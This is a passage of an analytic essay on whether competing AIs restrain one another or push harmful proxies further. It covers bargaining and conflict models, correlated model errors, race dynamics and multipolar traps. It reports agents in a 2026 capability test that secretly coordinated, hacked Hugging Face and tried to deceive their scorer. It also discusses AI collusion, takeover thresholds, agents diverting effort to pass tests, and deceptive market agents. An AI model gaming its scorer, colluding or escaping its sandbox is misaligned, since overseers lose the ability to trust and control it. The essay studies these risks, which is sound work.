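Carlsmith makes the same point by imagining a world of AIs that maximize staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies while they fight and trade with one another. This world has no dictator, and one might prefer it to a world with nothing but paperclips, but he asks how much better it would be and whether all the humans in it are still dead.

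A third AI that wanted only food would solve the problem in the example. If it were as powerful as the other two, a three-way Nash bargain would give each feature 2.81 and reach the best possible total of 8.42, even though none of the three AIs would have the right objective. With more features, though, each one that mattered would need its own AI, and nobody would know whether the list of those features was complete.

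People could also defend the food themselves. If they control two of the 21 units and nobody can take these away, they can keep food at 1. The two AIs then split the remaining 19 units, which brings the total to about 7.50. With a single AI that wants happiness, the same two units would still keep food at 1, but the total would be only 5.17. A small holding that people can defend therefore protects the food supply better than a second AI that doesn't care about food.

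This matches Carlsmith's conclusion that goodness needs enough power to protect it, but not absolute power. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people could keep even that much. He expects AIs to become so much more powerful than humans that humans would have nothing worth trading and no way to defend themselves. The AIs might agree to live together fairly peacefully, while people were too weak to be included. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the general worry but notes that some of the details are open to dispute. The AIs might be kind enough to leave people a tiny share, or they might find it hard to cooperate with one another. In the example, two units are less than a tenth of the budget, so even a little kindness would help a lot.

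A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay objected by pointing to population growth. Each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. If adding agents with different values were bad for those already here, each person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in a world of 8 billion. The reader doubts this, and also doubts that adding billions of AIs somewhat smarter than humans would make people worse off. The reader makes an exception for AIs that are warlike, don't integrate into human culture, or naturally band together against humans.

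The objection shows that people can have a smaller share of power and still live better, since newcomers also produce things. But the analogy leaves out how humans protect one another without meaning to. Everyone needs food, water and breathable air, so a selfish person who defends the local water supply also protects the neighbours. In the three-feature example, any human rival would want some food. AIs don't eat, so no number of them would protect the food supply unless their objectives gave them a reason to.

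### Unequal power and the cost of fighting

The two AIs in the example have equal power, and a rival helps less when power is unequal. Suppose they divide the 20 units according to their strength, and each spends its share on its own feature. If the stronger AI has 15 units, the total is 6.23, only slightly less than with an equal split. If it has 18, the total is 5.17. If it has 19, the weaker AI can't raise beauty above 0 with its one unit, and the total is 4.25, the same as with no rival.

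AIs might also waste resources on fighting. According to Millidge, players in multiplayer strategy games often form two large alliances of nearly equal strength that spend the rest of the game at war. No player wins, and the players have much less left for anything else. The next table shows what happens in the three-feature example if conflict destroys part of the budget and the two AIs split the rest.

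| Share of the budget lost to conflict | Total (the goal) |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 6.64 |
| 10% | 6.32 |
| 25% | 5.77 |
| 50% | 4.50 |
| 54% | about 4.25 |
| 75% | 2.17 |

Once conflict destroys about 54% of the budget, people do no better with two AIs than with one. The break-even point is high because doubling the resources spent on a feature adds only one unit of it, so the AIs can waste a lot before the total falls far. A different budget or goal would change the break-even point. The table counts only the lost resources, but a war between AIs might also kill people directly.

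Both AIs would do better to agree on a split than to fight, and very capable AIs might be good at finding such agreements. They could still fight if each overestimated its own strength, or if neither could trust the other to keep the agreement.

Whether several AIs can contain an aggressive one depends on how attack compares with defence. In a very simple model, one unit of attacking power cancels $k$ units of defending power. An AI that holds a fraction $s$ of all power can then defeat everyone else combined if $ks > 1 - s$, which means

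$$s > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If attack and defence are equally effective ($k = 1$), the attacker needs more than half of all power. That threshold falls to a tenth if attack is nine times as effective as defence, and to a hundredth if it is 99 times as effective. In the last case, any one of dozens of equally strong AIs could take over. The defenders would also have to act together and in time, so the real threshold is probably lower than the formula suggests.

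The safety that rival AIs provide depends on how well each can protect what it has, as well as on how many there are. Two AIs that can reliably defend what they have may provide more safety than a hundred that are easy to attack.

### Whether different AIs make different mistakes

The second AI helped in the example because its objective included something the first one's left out. If both objectives had included only happiness, the AIs would have agreed to reduce beauty and food to 0, and the total would have been 4.25. The objectives of AIs from different companies might well omit the same things, because developers train them in similar ways on similar data.

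There is good evidence that language models share mistakes of a simpler kind. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. One data set, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time, but pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average. In a larger data set of 349 models, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten possible answers. Pairs agreed 42.3% of the time there, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

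When two models were both wrong, they made different mistakes in 40% of cases on Helm, compared with the 67% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 58% and 87%. So a second model often makes a different mistake, but much less often than it would if the models were independent.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since two models that have nothing in common may both choose a wrong answer that looks much more plausible than the others. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more than other pairs. Even after Kim and colleagues accounted for such factors, pairs of more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any direct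 relationship between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure compares the agreement observed between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

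$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If independent models would agree 60% of the time and the two being compared agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

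AIs that share mistakes are also worse at noticing one another's failures, because they tend to miss errors they would have made themselves. When Goel and colleagues asked models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. When the questions were multiple-choice, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

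Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms ranking the same job applicants. Each firm used a language model picked at random from a set and interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with only about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent. Some of that 20% were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the agreement wasn't all error. But an applicant with an unusual background that all the models misjudge gains very little from having 20 firms to apply to.

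These studies cover answers to test questions and ratings of job applications, mostly by models that are now outdated. They don't measure whether AIs share flawed goals, and goals could vary more than answers do. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an agent's false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but its goals don't get corrected in the same way. If so, AIs might come to agree about the facts and still want very different things.

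For a rival to act as a brake on a particular harm, however, its objective has to include what the first AI's objective leaves out. Different goals are not enough to protect people. If one AI's goal is to make staples and another's is to make thumbtacks, both goals still omit food. Developers can most easily reward what they can measure, so many objectives are likely to omit the same hard-to-measure things. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

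Rivals provide less protection when they tend to omit the same things, but they may still provide some. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of omitting something essential. If the omissions are independent, two AIs will both omit it 1% of the time, which is a tenth of the risk with one AI. If the second AI shares the first one's omission half of the time, they will both omit it 5% of the time, which is half the risk with one AI.

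### Cooperation against people

AIs with different objectives and similar power could still work together at people's expense. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that such collusion isn't inevitable, and that people could therefore have very capable AIs check one another. In his view, developers can make collusion difficult by using diverse AIs, giving them opposed tasks and limiting how they communicate.

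This advice conflicts with the hope that AIs will bargain. Communicating freely, trusting one another and keeping agreements would help AIs avoid wars, but it would help them collude just as much. In the three-feature example, the two AIs didn't plot against anyone. They made an efficient deal about the things they wanted, and food fell to 0 because neither had asked for any. Preventing AIs from making deals would protect people from agreements like this, but it would also make destructive conflict more likely. Drexler's approach therefore works best where people are still in charge and use AIs as inspectors, and less well where the AIs hold power of their own.

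An incident in July 2026 showed that it can be hard to keep AIs from cooperating even when they run in separate environments. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and ran each one in its own closed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data and runs the leaderboard mentioned above. OpenAI later accepted the investigators' figure of 700, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*.

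The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. They were all trying to satisfy the same kind of proxy, which gave them a reason to share what they learned. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that agents often helped their peers when it did nothing for their own task. Some even risked failing their own task to help the group learn something. This should worry anyone who relies on AIs being too selfish to collude.

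Most of the agents in the incident were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, so it was not a test of rivals. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. AIs from competing companies with opposed objectives might have behaved differently. The incident is evidence against an easier safeguard, in which a developer runs many copies of a model separately and treats them as independent checks on one another. The attack went ahead even though roughly 500 of the agents did not take part.

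How the attack came to light is better evidence that rivals, or at least outsiders with their own interests to protect, can act as a brake. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and concluded on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

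Hugging Face also used its own AI for most of the work of detecting and analysing the intrusion, according to the company's statement quoted by Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Its staff first tried a leading commercial model, but the model's safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*, from iTnews, reports that they then switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The filters were a kind of proxy, since they blocked whatever looked like an attack and couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Because another company offered an alternative, the defenders still had a model they could use when the first one failed.

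The same episode shows how defenders can be at a disadvantage. Hugging Face complained that usage policies had hindered its investigation but not the attacker, though it added that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. An open model helps defenders who are blocked from using a commercial one, but attackers can download it too.

Hugging Face discovered the agents only after they had got in. That was soon enough to contain this attack, but resistance that begins after the first damage offers little protection against an AI whose first serious mistake can't be undone. Denying the AI the resources it would need to do such damage would protect people even then, provided that whoever holds those resources can withstand an attack.

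## How competition could push proxies further

Rivals can keep resources from an AI and replace it when it fails, but they also give it a reason to push its proxy further. Competition acts as an optimizer because each round moves resources to the competitors who do best on some measure, such as profit, votes, influence or growth. The measure works as a proxy for what people want, although nobody chose it for that purpose. A company could give its AI an excellent objective and still lose to a company whose AI pursued only profit.

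### The multipolar trap

The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). It describes *multipolar traps*, in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Once one does, the others have to follow or fall behind. They all end up in the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they valued.

One of his examples is fish farming. Suppose 100 farms share a lake and each would earn 1,000 a month in clean water. A filter costs 300 a month. Each farm without a filter pollutes the lake, which costs every farm, including itself, 10 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns 700. If one farmer switches his filter off, he earns 990 and the others earn 690. Switching off pays 290 more whatever the others do, so every farmer has a reason to do it. Once they all have, each earns nothing. In terms of Zhuang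 and Hadfield-Menell's model, clean water is a feature that the contest omits.

Alexander gives four reasons why such traps haven't already destroyed everything people value. Competitors often have resources to spare, can sacrifice only what is physically possible, often win by giving people what they want, and sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three. An employer has to let workers eat and sleep, for example, but a company run by AIs would not face that limit.

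He hopes for a "Gardener", a single entity that optimizes for human values and is strong enough to end the competition. He would therefore escape the trap by creating a dominant optimizer, which is dangerous according to the argument about extremal Goodhart. The Gardener would be safe only if its values were right or if it restrained itself.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. Whether that is enough depends on the payoffs. In the fish-farming example, a farmer who valued his neighbours' income at 5% of his own would still switch off the filter. He would keep it on only if he valued their income at about 30%.

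Another objection is that companies are fully trapped only when competition is so fierce that any extra cost would put them out of business. Many real companies have loyal customers, patents or savings, so they can afford some decency. Competition among AIs might be fiercer because software is easy to copy, but that is a prediction about future markets.

### Natural selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will shape AIs much as natural selection shapes living things. He imagines companies giving their AI agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company weakens this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options and so tends to do better. Other companies then copy that company, so selfish AIs can spread even if no one designs them to be selfish.

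Hendrycks contrasts this with an optimistic story in which one laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it cheaply and dominates the market. The laboratory's trustworthy researchers can then determine what nearly all AIs are like. He considers this story highly improbable. Its good outcome depends on the lack of serious competitors as well as the researchers' good intentions.

Natural selection among AIs requires variation, retention and differential success. The AIs must differ from one another, later AIs must inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits must help AIs spread more than others do.

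AIs seem likely to vary, because companies will adapt them to different tasks. But few companies train the strongest models, and the evidence on shared mistakes suggests that those models are already quite similar. If everyone rents the same three models, selection has less variation to act on, although different instructions and tools would still create some.

Retention is less certain. A developer can examine a successful AI and remove a trait before training its successor, whereas genes pass to the next generation without anyone's approval. If an AI won customers by lying, the developer could keep its skills and train it to be honest. The developer would have to know why the AI succeeded and be willing to give up some of that success. Hendrycks also expects AIs to take over developing new AIs, which would leave people with less influence over what the next generation inherits.

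The condition of differential success doesn't specify which traits succeed. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and people might likewise buy only AIs that are honest and obedient. This would work for traits that buyers can check, but if they can't check whether an AI is honest, they would reward the appearance of honesty, which is another proxy. Hendrycks also expects oversight to weaken as companies get used to AIs that have gone months without needing correction.

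Evolution has also produced cooperation, through kinship and through individuals returning favours. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms may fail between AIs and humans. Returning favours, for example, protects people only while they have something to offer.

If the three conditions hold, selection will occur, but its strength depends on how much advantage a harmful trait gives and how many rounds of competition take place.

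### The cost of restraint

An AI that stops short of the maximum loses ground to one that doesn't. Suppose three AIs start with equal strength and share the budget of 21 units from the example of happiness, beauty and food. Each wants one of the three features and spends its share on it. The AI that wants happiness drops every restraint, and its strength grows by 10% a round. The other two keep some restraint that people value, such as obeying the law, and grow by 8%. The budget stays fixed, and the AIs always divide it according to their strength.

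| Round | Happiness AI's share of the budget | Total (the goal) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33% | 8.42 |
| 50 | 56% | 7.99 |
| 100 | 76% | 6.68 |
| 150 | 89% | 4.72 |
| 161 | 91% | 4.25 |

By round 161, the two restrained AIs can no longer raise beauty or food above 0, and the total is the same as if the happiness AI had been alone from the start. The rivals acted as a brake because they wanted different things, but competition gradually removed that brake by favouring whichever AI grew fastest. If the other two AIs also drop their restraints, they keep their shares, but people lose whatever those restraints protected.

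If a round takes a year, people have more than a century to respond. Hendrycks suggests that several generations of AIs could eventually pass within minutes, though gaining real resources would probably take longer than changing software.

An AI that competes with others loses a little more of its position every round if it holds back, so it is under pressure to push its proxy further. An AI with no rivals is not under that pressure, because it would lose only the last few per cent of its score by holding back.

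Restraint can also be an advantage. Customers may prefer an AI they trust, and governments can fine one that breaks the law. In the example, if such effects were worth more than two percentage points of growth, the restrained AIs would take over instead.

### A race to build the first AI

Competition can also affect an AI before it is built, by making its developers hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between $n$ teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, winning depends more on capability than on neglecting safety.

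A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$, teams don't care who wins, and at $e = 1$, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They then all choose the same level of safety, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also loses $\varepsilon/n$, because its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

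$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or the team chooses complete safety if this is above 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with $\mu = 4$ and maximum enmity.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
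|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes this race more dangerous because teams can tell when a risk is worth taking. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by $e$. The leader can therefore be careful when it is far ahead, but has to take almost any risk to stay in front when its lead is small. In this model, the short leads on today's public rankings would be a bad sign.

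Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. With five teams and $e = 0.5$, the three chances of disaster in the table fall to 0%, 4% and 27%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

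The very simple model assumes that each team chooses once, knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and can eliminate that risk by being careful enough. In the model, a team with no competitors would therefore build a safe AI. But if nobody knows how to make an objective safe, slowing down helps only to the extent that developers use the time to find out how.

In the model, competition between developers can also lead to an AI without rivals. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful. If it becomes unopposed, it will have no competitors that might restrain it, and it will still be affected by the shortcuts its developers took.

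### The winner's curse

Competition can favour mistakes even if no competitor is reckless. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth 100 million dollars to any of them. Their estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20 million. The highest estimate averages about 111 million with two bidders, 131 million with ten and 150 million with a hundred. If each company bids its own estimate, the winner will usually pay too much, which is called the *winner's curse*. The optimizer's curse has the same mathematics, but involves one agent judging many options.

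Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their estimates, and they bid lower still when they have more competitors. An AI with a wrong objective can't make this correction, because it doesn't regard its high valuation as an error. If several AIs bid for a forest, the highest bid will tend to come from the one whose objective most overvalues clearing it.

A similar problem affects decisions to release an AI. Suppose a new kind of AI would do net harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in developers' estimates, and each developer releases it if its own estimate of the net value is positive. A single developer would release it 16% of the time. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

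Shared mistakes made rivals less useful as a check, but they would help here because the chance of a release would stay at 16% if all ten developers relied on the same test. Developers could get a similar benefit without sharing mistakes by pooling their estimates, or by treating the caution of others as evidence that their own estimate is too high. A close race makes them less willing to do either.

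### How one agent can cause another's failure

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five ways in which agents that optimize proxies can make one another fail. In *accidental steering*, several agents together push a system into an extreme state that none of them could reach alone. Each agent's proxy may work well across all the states that agent can reach by itself.

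In one of his models, each agent $i$ raises its own variable $x_i$, and the goal depends on the sum:

$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $a = 50$, the threshold $T$ is 40, and there are five agents. If each sets its variable to 8, the goal is 90. If each raises its variable to 9, the sum passes the threshold and the goal falls to 5. Each agent sees only its own variable, and in every state it has experienced, a higher value was better. Manheim compares this to overfishing, where fleets in different regions can together cause a collapse that none would cause alone.

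This is extremal Goodhart without a dominant AI. An AI that controlled all five variables could at least see their sum, although it might not know where the threshold was.

Accidental steering doesn't require intelligent agents either. Manheim cites two simple programs that raised the price of an ordinary biology book on Amazon to tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 27% more than the other, and the other always matches the first one's last price, a $50 book will cost more than $20 million after 54 rounds.

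In a *coordination failure*, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. If several research groups want the same scientific progress but spend most of their time competing for grants, less research gets done.

The other three failures involve an opponent that exploits a victim. In *adversarial optimization*, the opponent finds situations where the victim's model works badly and steers the victim into them. Manheim cites the energy company Enron, which profited from electricity markets that set prices with a known formula. In such a market, a company that owns power plants or lines can time maintenance so that the formula produces prices that benefit the company. In *input spoofing and filtering*, an opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence, as sellers do when they post fake reviews. In *goal co-option*, the opponent takes control of the computers the victim relies on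 and can change the victim's reward directly.

An opponent can cause extremal failure in an AI that would never have reached the extreme by itself. Limiting the AI's own optimization doesn't prevent this. Manheim says quantilizers and similar designs can help prevent accidental over-optimization and make an AI less likely to exploit others, but don't defend it against exploitative agents or failures of the whole system. He describes the failures seen by 2018 as minimally disruptive and accepts that there are valid arguments for regarding a singleton as the more important source of existential risk.

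### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played 20 customers, voters or readers, who compared two messages and chose the one they preferred.

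In one training method, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for misleading claims. In the paper's abstract, some increases appear beside gains from different models or training methods, so the table pairs results from the same models, all trained with text feedback.

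| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the original | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

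Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one post, a model trained with text feedback raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But some of the changes were tiny. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular.

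People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Honesty declined less consistently. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches again increased by an average of 18%, but false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average.

The experiment shows that an audience's approval can be a bad proxy for honest communication. It is weaker evidence about competition itself, because the training rewarded whichever of a model's own messages the audience preferred. A monopolist that trained its AI to be persuasive might get the same result. Competition adds a reason to do this training and a penalty for refusing. El and Zou note that real audiences have outside knowledge and may punish invented claims, but their simulated audience had little ability to do so.

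Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but studies from 2026 examine related questions. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), agents based on 13 frontier models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They were told to make a profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude, and false claims were the most common. The odds of an agent sending such an email were 1.58 times as high when it was short of stock and 1.65 times as high after it had received such an email from the same competitor.

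Selection would favour this behaviour only if it helped agents win, and the evidence for that is mixed. Li and colleagues found that a model's business performance did not predict how often it misbehaved. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that explicit permission to deceive made bidding agents lie more but did not help them win more contracts. According to *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short period of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in behaviour.

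The rules of a market can also change which behaviour is profitable. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers under financial pressure in a simulated market. When the market added warrants, a form of guarantee, to its reputation scores, deception fell almost to zero in two of three tests, and both sellers and buyers did better.

### When competition corrects a proxy

Some proxy failures put a competitor at a disadvantage. A company whose AI writes fake compilers will lose customers to one whose AI writes real ones. An agent that pursues a useless measure wastes resources, so its rivals can overtake it, whereas an AI with no rivals could pursue that measure forever.

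Competition pushes an agent's behaviour closer to whatever the contest rewards. This helps people when success depends on serving them, as it does when customers can tell a working compiler from a fake one. It doesn't prevent harm to people who aren't customers. A factory can make more money by poisoning a river, and competition will then favour it over factories that don't.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes another way in which markets could restrain a flawed AI. In his model, a company's AI has computing capacity $A$ and diverts an amount $b$ to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without doing the intended work. It maximizes

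$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + f(b),$$

where $\Pi$ is the company's profit, $f$ is the AI's proxy score, and $m$ is the share of profit that it expects to survive a possible loss affecting the whole economy.

If many AIs divert capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce and companies hire fewer people to work alongside it. Wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable, which gives every AI an incentive to divert less. But diversion also makes the common loss more likely, which lowers $m$. If the loss would destroy half of all output and its probability rises from 10% to 50%, $m$ falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Profit then counts for less relative to the proxy score, whose weight stays the same. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

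The AI shows this restraint only because its objective includes profit as well as the proxy score. If it optimized only the score, it would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

Pinter also considers a single AI that controls many companies. This AI has an added reason to divert capacity, because it takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its companies pay, but also an added reason not to, because its companies bear more of the common loss. Putting more companies under one AI can therefore increase or reduce diversion. Even in this simple economy, the number of rivals alone doesn't determine how far the AIs pursue their proxies.

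### Speed, reversibility and correction

An unopposed AI can go to an extreme as fast as its technology allows. Competition usually works more slowly, through many rounds of winning, losing and copying, so people have more time to notice what they are losing. But automated traders can react to one another faster than anyone can intervene, and a shared system such as a fishery can collapse suddenly after a long period without warning.

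A single competitor's failure is usually easier to reverse than an unopposed AI's, because others can replace it. A failure caused by competition itself is harder to reverse. Every fish farmer may know that the lake is dying, but a farmer who turns his filter back on alone loses another 290 a month. The farmers have to act together, or someone has to make them. Neither replacing a competitor nor getting the farmers to act together brings back a species that has died out.

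When rivals cause the failure, somebody will probably still have the power to correct it, at least at first, by passing laws, signing agreements or changing what a market rewards. An unopposed AI can be corrected only by people it allows to correct it. This advantage may not last. Hendrycks expects companies to hand over more and more decisions to AIs because those that refuse will lose, until people can no longer take the decisions back. The rivals could still stop one another then, but people would depend on at least one of them wanting to protect what people need.
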